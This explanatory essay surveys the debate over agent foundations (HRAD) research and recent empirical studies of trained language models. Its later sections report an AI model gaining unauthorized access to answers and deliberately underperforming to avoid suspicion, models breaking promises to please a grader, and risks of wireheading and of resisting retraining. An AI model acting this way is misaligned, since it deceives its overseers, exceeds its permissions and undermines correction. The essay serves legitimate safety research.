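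Shah was more optimistic about plans like this than about HRAD, because they are directly about the AI that people eventually build. The step from the provable algorithm to the practical one would still rest on experiments and informal argument, so it would be less certain than a proof.

Daniel Dewey, a program officer at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had raised similar doubts about HRAD in 2017. He noted that AIXI, which was very close to this kind of work, didn't seem to have been applicable to real AI systems. He also thought a set of axioms for good reasoning might demand too much computing power for any practical system. Dewey gave HRAD about a 25% chance of being applicable, and was about 75% confident that other research was more promising, especially research on AI that learns from humans how to reason. Tobias Baumann, commenting on Dewey's post, suggested that a sudden jump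 in AI capabilities might favour HRAD as the more principled approach, because people might have only one chance to get alignment almost exactly right. In his reply, Dewey did not accept that HRAD was more principled.

Nate Soares replied to Dewey that a basic understanding of topics such as counterfactuals should help people understand the first advanced AI systems in general, and so deal with deception, unstable goals and other failures. He said MIRI did not expect to solve each safety problem with a separate theorem.

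*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) calls Demski and Garrabrant's agenda "highly speculative" because it requires breakthroughs on old puzzles about self-reference before anyone can manage the risk. The paper proposes instead a safety layer that lets people force an agent to switch itself off. The agent is completely certain of its goals but has a "bureaucratic blindness" to this control. So some work on designing safe agents can go ahead without a solution to the problems of embedded agency.

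### Rice's three cases

Rice noticed that people arguing about HRAD often had different benefits in mind, and separated three cases for it. The first is deconfusion, MIRI's word for making a muddled question clear enough to work on. Being less confused about what agents are may help researchers avoid mistakes, even if they never find a precise theory. The second case depends on a precise theory for building an AI, and the third on a precise theory that predicts how any agent behaves.

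Rice's formula for the view that HRAD should be the top priority is

$$A \land \big(B \lor (C \land D) \lor E\big)$$

where $\land$ means "and", $\lor$ means "or", and the letters stand for these claims:

| Letter | Claim |
|---|---|
| A | Research on making machine learning safe is not promising |
| B | Even an imprecise theory of rationality would help align advanced AI |
| C | Researchers can find a precise theory of rationality |
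| D | They could use such a theory to help align advanced AI |
| E | They can find a precise theory that predicts any agent |

Suppose two people agree that A and C are true and that B and D are false. Then deconfusion alone is no use, and a precise theory exists but doesn't help. Their conclusions about HRAD then depend on E. If only one of them accepts E, they will reach opposite conclusions despite agreeing on the other four claims.

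People close to HRAD disagreed about E. Rob Bensinger of MIRI doubted that anyone could have such a theory in the critical period when advanced AI is still new, but thought the first two cases sounded about right. Wentworth, who was working mainly on this problem, accepted E. He thought E was enough to make HRAD the highest priority, but that the case for HRAD didn't depend on it.

Demski's case depended more on A and B. In 2018, Demski denied that there was a "true rationality" to discover, but thought that AI safety work was fairly hopeless while researchers were so confused about agency. Demski later agreed with Shah that MIRI's theory was unlikely to arrive in time to affect real AI systems, but was even more pessimistic about managing without it, and so worked on the assumption that it would arrive in time. Someone who expected ordinary safety research on machine learning to succeed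 would have little reason to work on that assumption.

The formula helps locate a disagreement, but it omits some of what people disagreed about. It has no deadline, so a theory that arrives after advanced AI would still make C true. One commenter also objected that HRAD could be the top priority without being sufficient for any of these purposes, because it might be one of several necessary pieces of research and the one other people were least likely to do.

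Rice and Manheim also make a more modest case, which they call incidental utility. HRAD might produce something useful for AI safety even if other research is more important. Wei Dai, for example, thought that decision theory could help researchers understand how an AI with a faulty way of making decisions might fail. This case is easier to defend, but it doesn't help anyone decide how much money or time HRAD should get.

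They also added the condition that AI safety matters, and collected objections that Rice's formula doesn't cover. One is that a better understanding of agency might help people build powerful AI sooner, leaving less time to make it safe. Rice and Manheim report that Dai gave this as a reason for giving up decision theory research. Another is that other kinds of research might reduce confusion better. Ngo was excited about deconfusion but wanted it to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic.

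### Later verdicts

AI companies were doing little agent foundations work by the time MIRI's agent foundations team left in 2024. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) counted two papers on "safety by design", a category that includes agent foundations. This could mean that the theory wasn't useful for trained systems, or only that companies had little reason to pay for research without quick results.

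Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, was much more positive and called the team "a slam dunk at the time". Sabien thought that it had done a lot of good research and that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. That would support the case for deconfusion, but it would not answer Shah's objection, which was about whether the ideas could make an AI system safer.

In a comment under a 2025 post by Alex Altair, an agent foundations researcher, Ngo described changing position dramatically over the previous few years and endorsed something very close to realism about rationality. Ngo now thought people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

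This change mainly affects C, whether there is a precise theory to find. *Something like realism about rationality* adds to Shah's argument that even a precise theory may be hard to apply to AI systems built without it, and this step would still hold despite the change.

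## What have trained AI systems shown about the two approaches?

People often ask agent foundations researchers what experiments they plan to run. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, replied that it was hard even to think how an experiment would be relevant. The powerful agents that Altair worried about did not exist yet, and building one to experiment on would be far too dangerous. Altair said that existing AI models weren't displaying the phenomenon in question. Altair instead spent the working day reading mathematics books, thinking hard, and trying to state and prove theorems.

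Altair also thought that researchers already had enough information about agents and only needed to understand it. Scientists usually observe something and look for the laws behind it. With AI, people know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation, and want to predict what will happen. For example, they might ask how many possible AI systems would seek the same things, such as power and resources, despite different final goals.

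Altair took computability theory, the study of what computers can and cannot calculate, as a model. Alan Turing worked out much of it in a 1936 paper, and Altair doubted that Turing had needed experiments.

### Theory without experiments

One commenter on the post argued that for every mathematical model that describes the world well, there are a great many elegant ones that don't, and only experiments can tell them apart. People and current AI models are both somewhat like agents, and experiments on the models are easy to run. The commenter saw little reason to trust a theory that describes neither to describe the first powerful AI. The commenter quoted Nate Soares, who expects the first artificial minds to be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal. The commenter also suspected that computation is unusually easy to formalize, and that agency may not be.

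Another commenter defended working from first principles, citing Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, Turing's machines, and Leo Szilard's answer to the question of whether an intelligent being could break the second law of thermodynamics. The commenter added that most experiments also lead nowhere, so a high failure rate counts against experiment as well as theory. The critic replied that working from first principles succeeded because scientists later tested the ideas and threw out the ones that failed.

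Turing's theorems are the best example for Altair because they needed no later test. But Turing had found the right definition of computation, while Altair admitted that agent foundations researchers were still working out which mathematical objects to study, and they cannot prove that they have chosen the right ones.

A third commenter compared the field to string theory, which physicists have struggled to test because it concerns extreme energies. One researcher objected that the aim was a theory of agency that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, not a theory of idealized superintelligence. The commenter answered that idealized superintelligence was still the method, even if it wasn't the goal, and asked to see the predictions. So a researcher may study ideal agents even when the goal is to describe existing ones.

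Altair's premise about existing models is weaker than it was in 2025. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., July 2026) cites a case that Anthropic had documented in its model Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It had to anticipate what people would think and plan around them. It did not redesign itself or escape human control, so Altair could still say that the most dangerous kind of agent does not yet exist. But researchers can now run experiments on systems that plan and deceive.

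### Do language models have utility functions?

The coherence theorems give one way to compare a trained system with an ideal agent. A utility function can represent the system's preferences if they are complete and contain no cycles. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the preferences of 23 large language models meet these conditions.

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Each question presented two outcomes and allowed only the answer "A" or "B". Models sometimes change their answers when the order of the outcomes changes, so the researchers asked each question in both orders, repeated the questions, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

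They then gave each outcome $x$ a utility that varies around an average $m_x$ with variance $v_x$. The probability $p$ that the model prefers $x$ to $y$ is

$$p = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ means the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time. The better this formula predicts answers that the researchers did not use to fit it, the more coherent the preferences are.

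The fit improved steadily as models got larger. The largest models had circular preferences, which a money pump could exploit, in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. Choosing by coin toss would produce them in 25%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models picked the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

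Nobody designed these models to satisfy the coherence theorems, so this is good evidence that training can move a system towards the ideal. But other results in the same work point away from the ideal. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between \$1,000 now and various sums up to 60 months later. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, as human choices tend to, and the pattern was stronger in larger models. Someone who discounts hyperbolically may prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but take the \$100 when the thirtieth day arrives. The usual ideal agent discounts at a constant rate and doesn't change its mind like this.

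The method also hides some departures from the ideal. Wentworth's committee of two, which won't swap A for B or B for A, would have to choose one of them under this method. The researchers treated confident and consistent answers as a sign of complete preferences. A stricter test would check whether a model that is evenly split between A and B starts to favour A when A is made slightly better. If the model stays evenly split, it has a gap in its preferences, as the committee does.

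Richens and colleagues showed how a researcher who sets a competent agent's goals can recover what the agent must know about its environment. *Utility Engineering* tries to recover the goals themselves from a model's answers to hypothetical questions. A model might answer these questions coherently but be guided by something else when it works on a task.

### Pleasing the grader

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader is often another program. A model could learn to do what its developers intended, or it could learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

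*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward-hacking, in which a model gets a high score by doing something its designers didn't intend. For example, a model seeks reward without reward-hacking if it sees that it could cheat on a software test, reasons that a grader would probably catch it, and so solves the problem properly.

Højmark and colleagues separated the two motives by changing what models believed about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version further on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an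 explicit promise. These are the rates at which they broke it:

| Version of o3 | Learned that the grader rewards finishing | Learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The researchers found a similar trend with harmless coding style choices, averaged over 14 tests. During the run, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers, while their choices between other authorities changed much less. In a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, training on reward hacking raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

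They used documents because a model might recognize a preference stated in the prompt as a test. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected alignment test results. But as a side effect of the documents, both early copies broke the promise much less often than before the extra training, perhaps because the documents drew attention to honesty in general. The difference between the copies is therefore better evidence than either rate alone.

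The strength of the trend also varied between tests, and it may not hold for other models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried and failed to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The models or their training may differ in a relevant way, so reinforcement learning may not always produce reward-seeking.

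Wentworth put wireheading and goal preservation mainly on the design side. Højmark and colleagues warn that an extreme reward-seeker might try to seize control of the reward process, which is wireheading. They also warn that a model might please its grader to protect some other goal from being trained away. Their method can't distinguish this model from one that wants approval for its own sake, since both do what they believe the grader rewards.

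*Utility Engineering* contains weak evidence about goal preservation. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and asked how much the model liked those futures. Larger models disliked them more, especially when the reversed preference was strong. The researchers stress that this doesn't show current models resisting changes to their values. Still, people can now study goal preservation in existing systems, and a proof that some ideal design keeps its goals wouldn't establish whether those systems do.

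### A theory of trained systems

Tests of today's models don't show what goals later models will have. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research, a safety organization whose staff worked on the o3 study, gave this as a reason for changing its priorities. It now focuses mostly on how trends in training, such as longer tasks, will shape future systems. This requires a theory of training rather than of ideal reasoning.

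*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* informally treats training as a process that selects patterns of thought. It mainly uses a diagram of causes and effects to show how a pattern such as "pass the tests" or "get a high score" could gain more influence over the finished model's behaviour. A pattern's influence also depends on how likely it was to begin with.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a mathematical version. Let $s$ be the amount of some trait in an answer, such as flattery, and let $T$ be its average over all the answers a model might give. A training step multiplies the probability of each answer by some factor $\omega$. The change in the average is then

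$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. The covariance is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to become more likely. The last term accounts for changes in the trait score of the same answer after the step, which can happen when researchers measure activity inside the network. This term is zero for traits visible in the answer itself.

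Suppose half of a model's answers are polite, and polite answers score 1 while the others score 0. If a training step makes polite answers 1.2 times as likely and the others 0.8 times as likely, the covariance between politeness and this multiplier is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.1. The share of polite answers therefore rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60%. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking when politeness wasn't part of the grading and polite answers just happened to be right more often.

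They tested the equation on a small language model learning multiple-choice arithmetic. Most training prompts included a hint from the user, but the grader rewarded only correct answers. Across runs, the hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time. After 100 training steps, models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. With four options, a random guess is right only a quarter of the time, so a model that is bad at arithmetic would earn more reward by copying hints that are right at least half the time.

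The equation closely matched the measured changes, as it should, because it follows from the definitions. The experiment mainly shows that researchers can estimate the equation's terms from samples. They need the model from after the training step to calculate $\omega$, so the equation accounts for a change that has already happened. A forecast also requires some idea of which traits will go together with reward.

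*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, goes further in this direction. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures the separate pressures in training that make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked the framework on several models and training methods. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. Checking for spelling mistakes helps with essays but does little for chess, while working out what the grader rewards helps with both.

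*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model, in which enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first. Plotted on logarithmic scales, the variety needed rises roughly in a straight line with the initial rarity of reward-seeking. For example, if reward-seeking that started 100 times rarer needed 10 times as much variety to become dominant, reward-seeking that started 10,000 times rarer would need about 100 times as much.

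These theories resemble the selection theorems Wentworth hoped for, since they concern what a selection process produces. They are less ambitious, because the researcher has to supply the list of traits, and they describe how common a trait is but not what structure inside the model produces it. But they start from machine learning, so much of Shah's worry about carrying a rough theory up through several levels doesn't apply to them. Experiments can also prove their predictions wrong, as Altair's critic had asked.

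### Which confusions matter

MIRI parted with its agent foundations team in 2024 and now concentrates on communication and public education. *We are confused about agency* questions the phrase in its title, which many researchers from that programme still use to justify their work. The post's author, who works in the field, puts the chance that "confused" is simply the wrong word at about 65%. Statistics, economics and learning theory already contain a lot of knowledge about agents. Agency may be like life, which has some general principles, such as evolution, but so many different mechanisms that nobody expects one short theory to explain them all.

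The author asks researchers to name particular confusions that matter for safety, such as how to build a powerful learning system whose knowledge people can read, or corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. The author connects both to what Abram Demski might call "understanding trust", because readable knowledge would let people trust an AI and corrigibility involves an AI trusting people. In the author's view, Demski's interest remains close to robust delegation.

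A commenter replied that the confusion lies in the existing theory of expected utility, and that its known faults are clues to a better theory, as puzzles about light were clues to relativity. The author thought that expected utility works well for ideal agents, and saw no reason to expect an equally clean theory of agents with limited computing power. Another reply was that any theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of unlimited ones as the limits disappear. The author agreed that this constrains what such a theory would be like, but said it doesn't show that one exists.

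They also disagreed about how much understanding safety requires. The author compared AI safety to landing on the moon, where engineers had a definite goal and needed only the science that served it. The other side thought AI safety had barely reached the equivalent of the first rocket equation. The author argued more generally that designing one system that works predictably is often easier than checking whether an arbitrary system works, so safety may need "deconfusion about a specific agent". This argument favours designing a specific agent over Wentworth's theory of every agent, but only if AI companies are willing to build the system researchers understand.

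Wentworth has continued to work on describing existing agents, with David Lorell. He claims to have a model of agents that resolves his most pressing confusions about what sort of thing human values are. Altair's critic cited this claim as an example of theory without enough testing, and said that many LessWrong users had explained why Wentworth's hypotheses don't fit the facts.

### Is there still time for theory?

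Even a useful theory could arrive too late. *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* (March 2026) describes an impression that many people consider theory too slow if advanced AI is close, and public warnings more urgent. It also suggests that AI might speed up the theory, and asks whether anyone has tried using it this way.

A colleague of Lorell's replied that Lorell tried to hand work to language models at least once a day. The colleague said the models were good at finding known facts and sometimes completed a proof that was technically difficult but conceptually simple. They had also recently begun to speed up the pair's programming dramatically, including for simple experiments. For new theory, they were almost always useless, producing relevant-sounding words that made no sense together. According to a later reply, written after newer models came out,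 those models were better at what earlier ones could already do, but it was too early to judge the rest.

AI has since proved major theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. If agent foundations were held back by a lack of proofs, the time argument would now be much weaker. Altair hoped the field might one day have as many researchers as nuclear physics, and AI could do much of the work those researchers would have done.

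But a famous conjecture has an exact statement, which mathematicians have usually agreed on long before anyone proves it. Agent foundations has few such statements. An AI could correctly prove a theorem about modules or goals, and we would learn nothing about real agents because the definition of a module or goal was wrong. Checking the proof by computer wouldn't reveal the mistake. Someone would have to compare the definition with people, bacteria or trained models, and AI can help with that too, by running the experiments.

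*Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026) shows how the work may now proceed. Its author, whom Ngo mentored, developed the mathematics with substantial AI assistance. The paper treats a person's present and future selves as players in a game. Under its new definitions of equilibrium, the players can get stuck in a bad outcome even if the person discounts the future consistently. Finding out whether people really sabotage themselves for this reason would require evidence about people.
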